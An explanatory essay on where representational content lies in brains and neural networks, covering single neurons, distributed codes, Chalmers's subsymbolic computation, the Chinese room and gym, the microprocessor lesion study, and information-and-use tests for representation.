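# At what level of a system is there representational content? Neurons, populations, circuits and learned features

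## The question: which parts of a system carry content

Cognitive scientists explain much of what people and animals do by supposing that something inside them stands for something outside them. Researchers often explain trained neural networks, the systems behind image classifiers and chatbots, in the same way. A part or state that stands for something is a *representation*. Brains and large networks have billions of parts, and almost nobody thinks every part is a representation. The question is whether the representations are in single cells, in large groups of cells, in the circuits that connect them, or only in the whole system.

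Suppose Anna sees her brother across a station hall and recognises his face. We can describe that half-second in several ways. Ions (charged atoms) flow through channels in the membranes of her nerve cells. A neuron in her temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, fires a burst of *spikes*, the brief electrical pulses by which most neurons signal to one another. Many thousands of neurons become active to different degrees, in a different pattern from the one a stranger's face produces. We can also describe Anna as a whole person and say that she recognises her brother.

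Her recognition is about his face, and it would be mistaken if the man turned out to be somebody else. The flow of ions is not obviously about him in that way. An ion channel opens when the voltage across the membrane changes, and it would open in the same way in a nerve cell of the gut. The spikes and the pattern are harder to place. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, says that very many cognitive scientists would refuse to call the state of individual ion channels or the colour of neurons a representation, while many would accept activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, as one. The field has no agreed principle for telling the two groups apart.

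### Content, vehicle and error

The *content* of a representation is what it is about. Its *vehicle* is the physical or computational item that carries it. On a road map, the vehicle is ink on paper and the content is where the roads run. The two can vary separately. For example, the string of letters "barn" means a farm building in English and a child in Swedish. Shea (2018) uses this example in *Representation in Cognitive Science* and thinks something similar happens in brains, where the same pattern of firing may stand for a place or a past episode, depending on how the brain processes it.

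Questions about content and questions about vehicles need different evidence. For an image classifier, a question about content is whether it represents dogs or only fluffy-looking things, and a question about the vehicle is whether a single artificial neuron or a pattern over many carries that content. The blog post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* points out that people who study trained networks use the word "feature" for both content and vehicles, sometimes meaning a dog's snout and sometimes the thing in the network that responds to snouts.

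Anything that has content can get things wrong, or *misrepresent*. Certain cells in a rat's hippocampus fire according to where the rat is, and the rat relies on them to reach food. If they fire as they would in another corner of the maze, the rat sets off in the wrong direction. For Shea, the purpose of the notion of content is to explain success by correct representation and failure by misrepresentation. The possibility of error also makes content puzzling, because whether the firing is correct depends on where the rat actually is, yet that fact seems to make no difference to how one neuron then drives the next.

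Representing something takes more than carrying information about it, at least in the thin sense of "information" that engineers use. In that sense, one thing carries information about another when its state changes the other's probability. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age because more rings make a greater age more likely. But Martínez notes that nothing in the tree reads the rings. If droughts leave a tree with fewer rings than years, a forester who counts them will get its age wrong, but it is odd to say that the tree got anything wrong. A map that shows a bridge where there is none is wrong, because people use the map to find their way. Egan draws the same distinction in *How to think about mental content*, where she describes the robust notion of representation, found in the philosopher Jerry Fodor, as one that allows for misrepresentation.

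Correlation also can't settle what a state represents, because there is too much of it. As Shea observes, any one state correlates with many conditions, and a neural state usually correlates most strongly with other neural states nearby, which people rarely take it to represent. Strength of correlation is a poor guide for another reason too: an animal may do well to treat something only weakly correlated with predators as a sign of one, since ignoring a real predator is so dangerous.

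The same event in Anna's brain can be described at the level of ions or, more coarsely, at the level of spikes. If the fine state F determines the coarse state C, then C cannot carry more information about her brother's face than F does. That is, I(face; C) ≤ I(face; F), where I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. So if content were nothing but information, the ions taken together would carry at least as much of it as the spikes. Anyone who thinks that content is absent at the level of ions and present higher up must hold that content requires something besides information.

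### Grain

*Grain* is how finely a description divides a system into parts and states. Suppose a neuron fires three spikes in a tenth of a second. If we divide that time into ten slots that can each hold at most one spike, the three spikes can fall in 120 patterns. A neuroscientist who records only the neuron's *firing rate*, the number of spikes per unit of time, treats all 120 patterns as one state. Treating many fine-grained states as one is called *coarse-graining*.

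Grain is different from physical size, though the two are easy to confuse. A firing rate describes a single cell coarsely, while a list of every spike in Anna's brain would describe something much bigger in fine detail. Talk of "levels" often refers to the relation between bigger things and their smaller parts, but List (2022), in *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality*, counts this as only one of several relations that can hold between levels.

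Another source of confusion is the vision scientist David Marr's 1982 claim that one must understand any information-processing device at three levels. For a cash register, the *computational* level covers the fact that it adds and why adding is the right thing for it to do. The *algorithmic* level covers how it represents numbers and the steps it uses to add them, for instance Arabic numerals with carrying. The *implementational* level covers the physical parts that carry out these steps, such as notched wheels or electronic switches. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, insist that these are levels of analysis, not levels of organisation, in which wholes sit above their parts.

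Their example is a brainstem network that turns signals about eye velocity into signals about eye position. One can ask what the network computes and why (it integrates, because position is the integral of velocity), what procedure it uses, and which cells carry out that procedure. All these questions are about a single network, and one could ask them again about a larger system that contains it.

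McClamrock (1991) had earlier found, in *Marr's Three Levels*, that Marr's scheme mixes two separate changes. One breaks a process into smaller steps, which is a change of grain. The other takes a part out of its context and describes it by its local properties alone. McClamrock shows that the context can change while the grain stays the same. In a computer program, the same raw number may be an instruction at one point and a piece of data at another. Assembly language replaces the numbers with readable labels that show which it is, but it divides the program into pieces of the same size. In a carburettor, the same valve is a choke above the fuel jets and a throttle below them.

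In Anna's case, moving from ions to recognition makes the description coarser, but it also adds her eyes, her brother and what she does next. If content appears along the way, it may come from the wider context rather than the coarser grain. A description of a neuron can include what drives it and what it drives without becoming any coarser, and only this fuller description gives any reason to say that the neuron's firing is about a face.

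Psychologists and philosophers also separate what a person does from what parts of a person do. In *Psychology, personal and subpersonal*, Drayson calls an explanation personal when it attributes beliefs or thoughts to the person, and subpersonal when it attributes psychological phenomena to something below that level, as when scientists describe part of a brain as representing or evaluating. Neuroscientists say, for example, that a cell "prefers" lines of a certain orientation. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Max Bennett and Peter Hacker object that one may not ascribe to a part what belongs to the whole. Daniel Dennett replied that some processes in parts of the brain are enough like guessing and deciding to justify extending those words to them, and that the wider use is warranted by what it explains.

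That dispute is about which words apply to which subjects. It is separate from the question of how finely a system is described, since even a very coarse description of Anna's entire brain is still subpersonal. Not everything here depends on the dispute, because saying that a pattern of activity represents a face does not imply that the pattern recognises anybody.

### Neurons and networks

A neuron's firing rate usually varies with some property of what the animal perceives or does. This dependence is the neuron's *tuning*. A neuron tuned to vertical edges fires fastest when a vertical edge falls in the right part of the visual field, and more slowly as the edge tilts.

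Artificial networks have *units* in place of neurons. Each unit holds a number, its activation. Units are arranged in *layers*, and every connection from one layer to the next has a *weight*, a number that training adjusts. In the simplest design, a unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight of its connection, adds the products and applies a fixed function f to the sum to get its own activation, a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …).

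The state of a layer is a list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in the layer's *activation space*, a space with one axis for each unit. A layer of three units with activations 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 is at the point (0.2, 0.9, 0.4). A *direction* in this space corresponds to a single unit if it runs along one axis, and involves several units if it runs at a slant. The distance of the state along the direction midway between the first two axes is the sum of the first two activations divided by √2, or about 0.78. Units and directions are both candidate vehicles of content. A *learned feature* is a direction that researchers have found in a trained network and claim stands for one property.

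### Local, distributed and sparse codes

In a *local* representation, each item has its own unit, so three units can represent three people. In a *distributed* representation, a pattern across the units carries the content, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Three units that can each be on or off have eight possible patterns. More generally, n such units can represent n items with a local code and 2ⁿ with a distributed one, according to *Storing sequences in binary tournament-based neural networks* (2014).

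Each of the three units is on in four of the eight patterns, so learning only that the first unit is on narrows eight people down to four. Whether that unit carries any content of its own depends on how the people are assigned to the patterns. Suppose the eight differ in whether they have a beard, glasses and a hat, and the first unit is on for exactly those with beards. Then the unit is a good candidate for a vehicle with the content *beard*, although the code for individual people is distributed. If the assignment is shuffled so that the first unit is on for four people who have nothing in common, the code has the same capacity, but the unit no longer corresponds to anything one could name.

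So a network can be distributed with respect to one kind of content and local with respect to another. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who did much to develop the idea of distributed representation in the 1980s, as saying that units may correspond to conceptual primitives or may have no particular meaning as individuals. The paper argues that there is no reason to expect individual units to have meanings, since every unit takes part in representing every content. This removes the presumption that single units have content, but we can't conclude from it that a given unit lacks content, as the example of the bearded men shows.

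Single units are also hard to interpret. A popular method called activation maximisation searches for the image that excites a chosen unit most, and a person then says what the image shows. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) describes three runs on one unit, with slightly different starting points and objectives. The results conflicted, pointing to cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies.

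In a *sparse* representation, only a small share of the units is active in any pattern. With a hundred units, a local code can represent 100 items, while there are about 75 million patterns with exactly five active units and about 10³⁰ patterns with any number active. Two five-unit patterns picked at random share 0.25 active units on average. *The Neuro-Symbolic Brain* (2022) proposes using random sparse patterns as symbols. Any overlap between two such patterns is accidental and meaningless, but a large enough piece of one pattern identifies the whole. *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima* (2012) describes codes in which concepts that share attributes also share active units. In these codes, unlike in random ones, a group of shared units might well have the shared attribute as its content.

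Some authors define these terms by geometry instead. *Learning to See Analogies* (2020) calls a scheme local if its patterns are orthogonal, meaning that the products of their corresponding activations sum to zero, and distributed if they are not. For on/off units, this is nearly equivalent to the earlier definition, since orthogonal patterns have no active unit in common. The definitions differ once activations can be negative. For example, the patterns (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) are orthogonal, yet both use the same two units. Each pattern has its own direction but no unit of its own, so a search for content one unit at a time could miss two separate vehicles.

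### Content in the parts and a mind in the whole

This section asks which parts of a system carry content. Even if some parts do, the system may not have a mind, though the two questions are easy to confuse. Shea describes Moniac, a machine that models the British economy with water in tanks. The water levels stand for national income, imports and tax, but nobody supposes that the machine thinks. One could object that the levels have content only because the machine's builders gave it to them, but Shea's other cases avoid this objection. For example, a person walking down a crowded street continually adjusts their gait to the path and to other people, using processes that track the surroundings without reaching awareness. If those processes involve representations, as Shea holds, then content does not require consciousness, even in a creature that has both.

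On Shea's account, a representation can have content without a mind that understands it. If content required an inner reader, that reader would need representations of its own, and then a further reader to understand those.

The system as a whole may still constrain the representations in its parts. Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium* summarises a more recent argument by Shea that if a system is an agent, its representations must be coherent in some sense, and something in the system must keep them coherent. The question of vehicles is still open in the same collection. Fintan Mallory argues that no one component of a language model, whether single neurons, patterns of activation or regions of activation space, should count as the vehicle to the exclusion of the others. Daniel Burnston and Tomás Ryan think it was a mistake in the debate about brains to treat the spiking of single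 neurons as fundamental.

The literature offers five main criteria for deciding which parts carry content:

- Role in computation: the part must do something in the computation by which the system performs its task, beyond keeping the machinery running.
- Information and use: the part must carry information about a thing, and the system must use that information in a way that can go wrong.
- A receiver: something must respond to the part's state and do better or worse according to how well the response fits the world.
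- Re-identification: there must be a way to say when the same vehicle has occurred again, at another time or in another network or brain.
- Causal grain: content belongs to the grain at which interventions on the parts predict what the system will do.

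## Computation below the level of representation

To decide whether a part has a role in a computation, we must first know what the computation operates on. A program that sorts names operates on whole names, while a neural network operates on the activations of single units. Chalmers (1992) argued in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room* that the smallest items a computation operates on need not be the items that have meaning, and that in many networks they are not. If he is right, a single unit can lack content even when the network cannot work without it.

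### Tokens and representations

A *computational token*, in Chalmers's terms, is an item that a system manipulates as it computes and that is atomic, meaning that no step of the computation treats its parts separately. (The pieces of text that language models process are also called "tokens", but they are something else.) A representation is whatever carries the meaning.

In traditional, *symbolic* AI programs, the items that the program manipulates are also the items that represent things. Programmers often wrote these programs in LISP, a language whose basic items are "atoms" such as CLYDE and ELEPHANT. The expression (IS-A CLYDE ELEPHANT) records that Clyde is an elephant. ELEPHANT is a token because the program copies and compares it as a whole, and it also stands for elephants. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, made both properties part of what they meant by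 a symbol.

In *connectionist* models (the neural networks of the 1980s) with distributed representations, the tokens are single units and connections, but a pattern of activation over many units stands for elephants. Chalmers calls this *subsymbolic* computation, in which "the level of computation falls below the level of representation". Whether computation is subsymbolic doesn't depend on hardware, since an ordinary computer can simulate a network without changing which items in the network have meaning.

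We can lay out the argument about single units in four steps:

1. The tokens of a network are its units and connections.
2. In a distributed network, the items with meaning are patterns over many units.
3. No single unit or connection is such a pattern.
4. Therefore no single unit or connection has meaning.

The conclusion follows only if the second premise means that patterns are the *only* items with meaning. A whole and its parts can both have content. The sentence "dogs bark" has content, and so does the word "dogs", though the letter "d" has none. The argument needs some reason to think that units are like letters rather than words.

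Chalmers gives two reasons for attributing representational content to patterns of activation rather than to single units. The first is that connectionists do not intend single units to carry meaning, though this is a fact about the modellers more than about the network. The second is that units differ from one another only in their degree of activation, so nothing in a unit could make it represent elephants rather than apples. A pattern, by contrast, has internal structure that can reflect the features of the thing it represents.

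### Smolensky's hypothesis and a later version

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, had already proposed a *subsymbolic hypothesis* about what he calls the intuitive processor, which is responsible for people's perception, fluent speech and practised skill, but not for conscious rule-following. The hypothesis has three parts. The state of the processor is a list of numbers, one for each unit, which changes according to a differential equation. Complex patterns over many units carry the meanings of our conscious concepts, and each unit takes part in many such patterns. Finally, a complete, formal and precise description of the processor is generally feasible only at the level of units. Descriptions in terms of concepts will be incomplete, informal or approximate, much as classical mechanics approximates quantum mechanics.

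The argument for representing concepts as patterns of activity is based on how little a single unit can do. Symbolic programs can perform very complicated operations on their symbols, so the symbols can have simple meanings, like those of words. A unit only adds up weighted inputs and transforms the sum. If each unit had a word-like meaning, the network could model how one idea calls up another, and perhaps how quickly people name words, but Smolensky thinks it could not determine whether a sentence is grammatical. Because the operations are so simple, the relation between units and meanings has to be more complicated.

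Smolensky still holds that units have meaning. He calls their activities "subsymbols" and says that they correspond to fine-grained features. His example is a network by David Rumelhart and James McClelland that turns English verbs into their past tense. It represents "go" as a large pattern over units for features of sound, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". Each unit in the pattern has a definite meaning, though none means *go*, so a unit below the level of concepts can still have content. Chalmers describes Smolensky's paper as the best account of the assumptions behind connectionism, but Smolensky's hypothesis does not imply Chalmers's stronger claim that units carry no content at all.

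Smolensky also warns against equating units with neurons. He leaves open whether a unit's activity corresponds to one neuron's firing rate or to the average rate of many. If it is the average of many, a proof that units lack content would apply to groups of neurons, not to single cells.

Chalmers's more recent commentary, *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, applies the idea to language models. It separates two claims that are often both called "language of thought". The first is that thinking involves representations structured like sentences, and the second is that thinking consists of computation on the basic items of those sentences. Chalmers accepts the first but rejects the second. A language model may hold a separate representation for each word of "Biden is president", but each of these is a vector, a long list of activations, and the model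 computes on the activations.

Here Chalmers says only that the individual units of such vectors *often* lack any clear meaning. This is easier to defend than the 1992 claim, and it allows for the units in language models that do respond to one recognisable thing. He also takes the success of deep learning as strong evidence that these networks are not just carrying out a coarser symbolic program. That evidence is indirect, since it depends on known symbolic programs failing to match the networks and not on inspecting what the networks compute.

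### Eight bits and a pattern of activity

One could object that symbolic programs also compute below the level of representation. A computer might store ELEPHANT as eight bits, say 01000101, and its circuits work on bits, so one could ask why the bits are not the real tokens.

Chalmers replies that the eight bits always enter the computation as a chunk and are an arbitrary label. If we replace 01000101 with an unused string of eight bits everywhere it occurs, the program will behave exactly as before. The bits are to ELEPHANT as the letters C, H, A, I and R are to the meaning of "chair". They implement a computation on atoms, and his rule is that when one computation merely implements another at a higher level, we should look for meaning at the higher level.

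He adds that the bits are not "individually causally efficacious". Taken literally, this is too strong, because flipping a single bit would leave the machine with a different symbol. But each step of the program does seem to depend only on which symbol is present, and no step responds to the third bit of ELEPHANT as such.

A distributed pattern is supposed to differ on both counts. Each unit has its own connections and its own effects on later units, and the pattern is not an arbitrary label. According to Chalmers, if we exchanged the patterns for elephant and dog, the network would stop working properly, and adjusting the weights to compensate would interfere with its other representations. A made-up layer of two units shows how this can happen:

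| Animal | First unit | Second unit | Sum | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cow | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Dog | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Fox | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The sum of the two units' activations is positive for the large animals, and the first minus the second is positive for the wild ones. A later unit can detect wild animals by weighting the first unit by 1 and the second by −1, and becoming active when the result is above zero.

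If we now exchange the patterns for elephant and cow, the wild animals have the patterns (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the tame ones have (1, 0) and (−1, 0). With weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t, the later unit is active for both wild animals only if w₂ > t and −w₂ > t, which requires t to be negative. It is inactive for both tame animals only if w₁ ≤ t and −w₁ ≤ t, which requires t to be zero or more. So no choice of weights and threshold classifies all four animals correctly, although any three can be classified correctly.

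The example supports Chalmers, but it also shows a limit to his claim. Suppose the two units trade places and each keeps all its connections. The elephant's pattern becomes (0, 1) and the cow's becomes (1, 0), as in the exchange that failed. This time the dog and the fox have traded patterns too, and the network works as well as before. So the elephant's pattern, taken alone, is arbitrary in the way that ELEPHANT's eight bits are, but we can't freely change how the patterns for different animals are related to one another.

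If Chalmers is right, transistors and the units of a distributed network lack content for different reasons. Once we know which symbols a computer is holding and what it does with them, we can explain its behavior without mentioning transistors, and another kind of switch would have worked equally well. We do need the units to explain what a distributed network does, but the meaning belongs to the patterns they form. Being spread over many parts does not account for this difference, since the computer's symbol ELEPHANT is itself spread over eight bits. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, two critics of connectionism, pointed out that a representation distributed over many neurons can still be atomic. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, accepts this but answers that it need not be.

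Binary numbers are a harder case for the view that units lack content. In the eight-bit pattern 00000101, the binary form of five, the third bit from the right records a four and the last bit records a one. The circuit that adds two numbers works through the bits column by column, so each bit has its own effect. The patterns are also not arbitrary, because if we swapped the patterns for five and six and left the adder alone, the computer would get five plus one wrong. By both of Chalmers's tests, a binary number is more like a distributed pattern than like ELEPHANT. Yet each bit seems to mean that a certain power of two is or isn't part of the number.

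Chalmers could reply that a binary number is a complex expression made of simpler representations, and he does say that distributed patterns are not. But we would have to find out whether a particular network's patterns are made of simpler representations. Showing that every unit has its own causal role wouldn't settle this, because parts with content would have causal roles too.

### Lesions in a microprocessor

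Neuroscientists often study a part of the brain by recording when it is active or by seeing what goes wrong without it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried such methods on a device that engineers already understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor with 3,510 transistors that was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in the Atari games console. The processor's "behaviours" were three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation was slow and covered only the start-up of each game.

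"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" simulated a chip running three video games and removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time to see whether each game would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped one or two of the games. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that a transistor needed by only one game was specific to that game, and call it, for example, a "Donkey Kong transistor".

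Jonas and Kording call this conclusion grossly misleading. The transistors implement simple functions, such as adding two bits, and a transistor seems specific to Donkey Kong only because the other two games happen not to need its function when they start. A fourth game might well need it. We can add that the transistor cannot misrepresent Donkey Kong, even if it sticks, causing the processor to add incorrectly and perhaps crashing the game. Removing the transistor shows that the game depends on it, just as the game depends on the power supply.

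Recording transistor activity was no more reliable. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike and plotted transistors' spike rates against the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. They knew from the chip's design that the five they show as examples had no direct role in setting pixel brightness, and they suspect that the tuning came from differences between stages of the game.

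Jonas and Kording also analyzed the processor at a coarser level, reducing the activity of all the transistors to six underlying components and comparing these with 25 known signals in the processor. One component closely followed the clock, which keeps the processor's operations in step, and another followed the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. A simple analysis could therefore find signals carried by the population. But the clock signal helps keep the processor running, and a pattern across thousands of transistors can follow it without representing anything in the game.

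Jonas and Kording's study shows that neither tuning nor the effect of a lesion is enough to establish content, whether in single parts or in populations. It does not prove that single neurons lack content. Jonas and Kording urge caution in generalising from processors to brains, and they mention that losing a single neuron, such as H1 in the fly, can markedly affect behaviour. We can confidently dismiss the idea of a Donkey Kong transistor because we know what the transistor does, but nobody knows this about most neurons.

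### The Chinese room and the Chinese gym

One could argue that if a computer's transistors mean nothing, the whole computer means nothing. The best-known argument that moves from parts to whole in this way is in Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), though it is about understanding, which is more than having content. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English that tell him which symbols to hand out in response to which others. He knows no Chinese and can identify the symbols only by their shapes. To people outside, his answers look like those of a native speaker. He has carried out the whole program and still understands no Chinese, so he concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

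The most common answer to Searle's Chinese Room argument is the *systems reply*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains that, on this reply, we are considering the wrong agent. The man does not understand Chinese, but the whole system, which includes him, the rules and the paper, does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese.

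In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, Copeland thinks that defenders of the systems reply claim too much, because they simply assert that the system understands. His own objection is that Searle's argument is invalid, because the man's inability to understand doesn't imply that the system can't understand. By the same reasoning, a company has never exported anything if its cleaner hasn't. This objection doesn't commit Copeland to the view that any actual program understands, and he doubts that the story-reading program Searle had in mind did.

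The memorising version is valid, but it needs the extra premise that if a person cannot do something, no part of that person can do it. Copeland offers a counterexample in which rogue researchers install a program on a small patch of a captive's cortex, and the patch proves theorems in tense logic, the logic of past and future. The captive sees the proofs on a screen but does not understand them. A defender of Searle could reply that the patch proves nothing and only produces strings that logicians read as proofs. But the premise about parts would then need an argument, and Copeland finds none in Searle.

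In 1990 Searle extended the argument to connectionism, replacing the room with a gym full of people who speak only English and who carry out the operations of a network's units and connections. In Copeland's more detailed description, the players pass each other plastic counters, green for excitation and red for inhibition, and the number of counters represents the weight of a connection. No player understands Chinese, and Searle concluded that the gym as a whole could never learn the meaning of a Chinese word. This inference from part to whole is as invalid as it was in the original argument, and the error is more obvious here because each player performs so little of the computation.

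Copeland's second objection is that the gym only simulates a network, so the network might understand even if the gym doesn't. Searle insists that a simulated storm leaves nobody wet, so he can't assume that a network lacks whatever its simulation lacks. Copeland accepts that an exact simulation of a computation is that computation, but he doubts that people with counters could exactly simulate a network that might have a thousand million million connections. This part of his answer is weaker, since a thought experiment may stipulate unlimited people and patience. Copeland replies that intuitions about a world so unlike ours are not worth much.

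The players in the gym are people, so the parts of this system have plenty of content. A player may be thinking about the list of names in her hand or how many green counters she has left, but these thoughts are not about the subject of the Chinese questions. If some pattern across the gym is about, say, a restaurant, then the parts and the whole have content on different subjects, and the content of one could not be inferred from the content of the other.

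Chalmers developed his distinction between tokens and representations to answer Searle, who had summed up his argument as the claim that syntax, the rule-governed handling of symbols, is not enough for semantics, their meaning. Chalmers objects that the brain is a counterexample. At some level it too only follows rules, since whether each neuron fires depends on properties of its inputs that have nothing to do with meaning. He proposes the narrower principle that handling items according to rules at one level never gives meaning to items at *that same level*. This would count against the symbol ELEPHANT having meaning, because the program handles it directly, but would still allow distributed patterns to have meaning, because the network's rules apply only to units.

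Chalmers offers the principle as a conjecture and discusses several replies on behalf of symbolic programs. He thinks the most promising reply is that ELEPHANT gets its meaning from its interactions with other symbols, so that the meaning is internal to the system but not to the symbol. It might then be more natural, he thinks, to assign content to the whole pattern of interaction. The two-unit layer makes this reply look stronger than he allows, because the elephant's pattern in that layer was also fixed only by its relations to the other patterns. If such relations can give content to a pattern, it is hard to see why they could not give content to a symbol or a single unit.

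### Networks with one concept per unit

Chalmers classifies networks with a single unit for each concept as symbolic, because in them the token and the representation are the same item. This is consistent, but it limits his argument to networks whose representations are distributed. We therefore have to establish that a network's representations are distributed before we can use the argument to conclude that its units lack content. As the example of the bearded men showed, a network's representations may also be distributed for some kinds of content and not for others.

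Chalmers has a reason to expect that, for many purposes, useful networks will be distributed. If "girl", "loves" and "John" each have one fixed unit, then "the girl loves John" and "John loves the girl" activate the same three units, so the network can't distinguish them. In a distributed network, the pattern for "John" can vary with the word's place in the sentence. But this shows only that one fixed unit per word isn't enough by itself. A network might still have such units alongside other machinery that represents who loves whom.

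### Units as microfeatures

Smolensky holds that each unit stands for a feature too fine to have an everyday name, often called a *microfeature*. This view is a stronger challenge to Chalmers because it applies to distributed networks. Chalmers gives it some support when he says that the internal structure of a pattern systematically reflects what the pattern means. If one part of the pattern for an elephant reflects the animal's size, we could say that this part represents size.

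*The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* objects that assuming from the start that single units stand for microfeatures begs the question. Saying that the microfeatures are too complex for people to grasp does not help, since that claim needs at least as much support as the claim that we could understand them. The paper also notes that if single units do stand for microfeatures, a supposedly distributed network begins to look like a local one. It likens such a network to a biological classification, in which we find an organism's family by asking which broader groups it belongs to, and each group has its own meaning.

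The objection is fair, but assuming that units mean nothing is equally question-begging. The matter cannot be settled with the past-tense network, because its designers chose what the input and output units would stand for. Many networks also have *hidden* units between the input and output units, and nobody prescribes their activations. Smolensky himself says that working out what such units represent is a task for research.

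The two-unit layer suggests another possibility, that part of a pattern's structure can have a meaning of its own even if no single unit does. The layer's structure reflects size and wildness, but size corresponds to the sum of the two activations and wildness to their difference. Neither unit alone separates the large animals from the small or the wild from the tame. The first unit, for example, distinguishes elephants from dogs and is at zero for the other two animals. If anything smaller than the whole pattern has content here, it is a direction in activation space that combines both units.

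### Who does the interpreting?

Early in his paper, Chalmers treats an item as a representation if *we* interpret it as one, to avoid assuming that any system has real meaning of its own. In a distributed network, the items we interpret are then larger than the items the network computes on. But on this definition, saying that units have no content means little more than that nobody has assigned them any.

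This makes the classification of a network as symbolic or subsymbolic depend on what the interpreter is asking about. The past-tense network is subsymbolic if we are asking about words, because the representation of "go" is a pattern over many input units. But each of those units has an interpretation if we are asking about sounds, so the network then counts as symbolic. If a hidden unit has no known interpretation, that may only be because nobody has looked for one yet.

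Chalmers also argues that patterns could have meaning of their own, independent of our interpretation, because a pattern has internal structure and a unit has none. But this argument concerns only what philosophers call *narrow* content, which depends on nothing outside the system, so a brain in a vat could have it just as a brain in a body could. He sets aside content that depends on the outside world because Searle's argument was not about it. Yet the cells in a rat's hippocampus have content of this kind when they misrepresent where the rat is.

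For content of this second kind, Chalmers allows that one might fairly say a representation labelled DOG refers to dogs if actual dogs trigger it, even if it has no internal structure. On those terms, a single unit or neuron could also refer to dogs if it had the right connections to them.

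## Information, use and the possibility of error

Whether a unit has the right connections to dogs depends on the causes and effects of its activity. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns this idea into three conditions that researchers can test on trained networks. A pattern of activation represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform a task, and if the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property. Harding takes these conditions from philosophers, including Shea, and offers them as building blocks for a theory, not as a definition.

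The conditions don't specify how many units a representation must involve. Harding applies them to the list of activations in a layer, but a list can have a single entry, so we can also ask whether one unit meets them.

### The three conditions and their tests

Suppose a network takes in a sentence s and has activations h(s) at some layer. The later layers, the *downstream* system, turn h(s) into an output that is better or worse for the task. Let Z be a property of the input, such as whether a certain word is a noun or a verb.

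The first condition requires enough mutual information between Z and h, where I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h). H(Z) is the *entropy* of Z, our uncertainty about it in bits, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations. Harding tests this condition with a *probe*, a simple model trained to predict Z from h(s). The probe gives probabilities, and its *loss* measures how badly they fit the true labels. The average loss can't be smaller than H(Z | h), so I(Z; h) is at least H(Z) minus the average loss. If nouns and verbs are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit, so an average loss of 0.2 bits on new sentences shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about the part of speech. A high loss doesn't show that the activations lack the information, because a better probe might achieve a lower one.

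The information belongs to the activations over the whole range of inputs. We can't infer anything about a word from an activation of 0.7 until we know which activations go with nouns and which with verbs.

For the second condition, we remove the information and see whether the output gets worse. Harding calls this an *ablate* intervention. It replaces h(s) with a new list a(h(s)) and has to do two things:

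- It makes every plausible, successful probe g for Z less certain: H(g(a(h(s)))) > H(g(h(s))).
- It leaves the predictions of probes for other properties almost unchanged.

The output must also get worse in the way we would expect. Suppose a network has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If both go to 50% when we remove information about singular and plural, the network was probably using that information. If it instead gives "was" 99%, its output may be worse, but this is no evidence that it was using the information. The "Donkey Kong transistor" fails the same requirement. Removing it stops the game, but we have no reason to think this makes the processor uncertain about anything in the game.

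The test for the third condition is a *correct* intervention, which moves the probes' predictions towards the true label while leaving other properties unchanged. If the output improves in the expected way, h(s) had misrepresented Z. In one of Harding's toy examples, the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that some layer represents "waltzes" as a verb. If pushing that layer's activations towards "noun" makes BERT rate the sentence as more acceptable, this supports the suspicion. A researcher can also push an accurate state towards a false label and check whether the network makes the mistake expected from that label.

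### Why information cannot choose a grain

The spikes in Anna's brain can't carry more information about her brother's face than the ions that determine them. Information theorists call the general principle the *data-processing inequality*, and it has a short proof. Let X be a property of the world, F a fine state and C a coarser one. Since F determines C, the chain rule for mutual information gives

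I(X; F) = I(X; C) + I(X; F | C).

The last term is the information the fine details add about X once we know C, and it can't be negative. The coarser description therefore never carries more information about X than the finer one, and they carry the same amount if the details are irrelevant.

The inequality also applies when we leave parts out. The state of one cell is a function of the brain's full state, so the full state carries at least as much information about anything as the state of any cell or population does. If information were all that mattered, we would never have a reason to choose a cell or population over the whole brain as the vehicle of content.

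Measuring cells one at a time can completely fail to show which ones matter. Suppose that cells A and B are each active half the time, independently of each other, and that a light is on whenever exactly one of them is active, a relation called *exclusive-or*.

| Cell A | Cell B | Light |
|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | off |
| inactive | active | on |
| active | inactive | on |
| active | active | off |

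When A is active, the light is on half the time, and the same is true when A is inactive. So A alone carries zero bits about the light, as does B, but together they carry one bit, which is enough to determine whether the light is on. If instead B copies A and both are active exactly when the light is on, each carries one bit and the pair still carries only one. So we can't work out how much information a population carries by adding up how much each cell carries.

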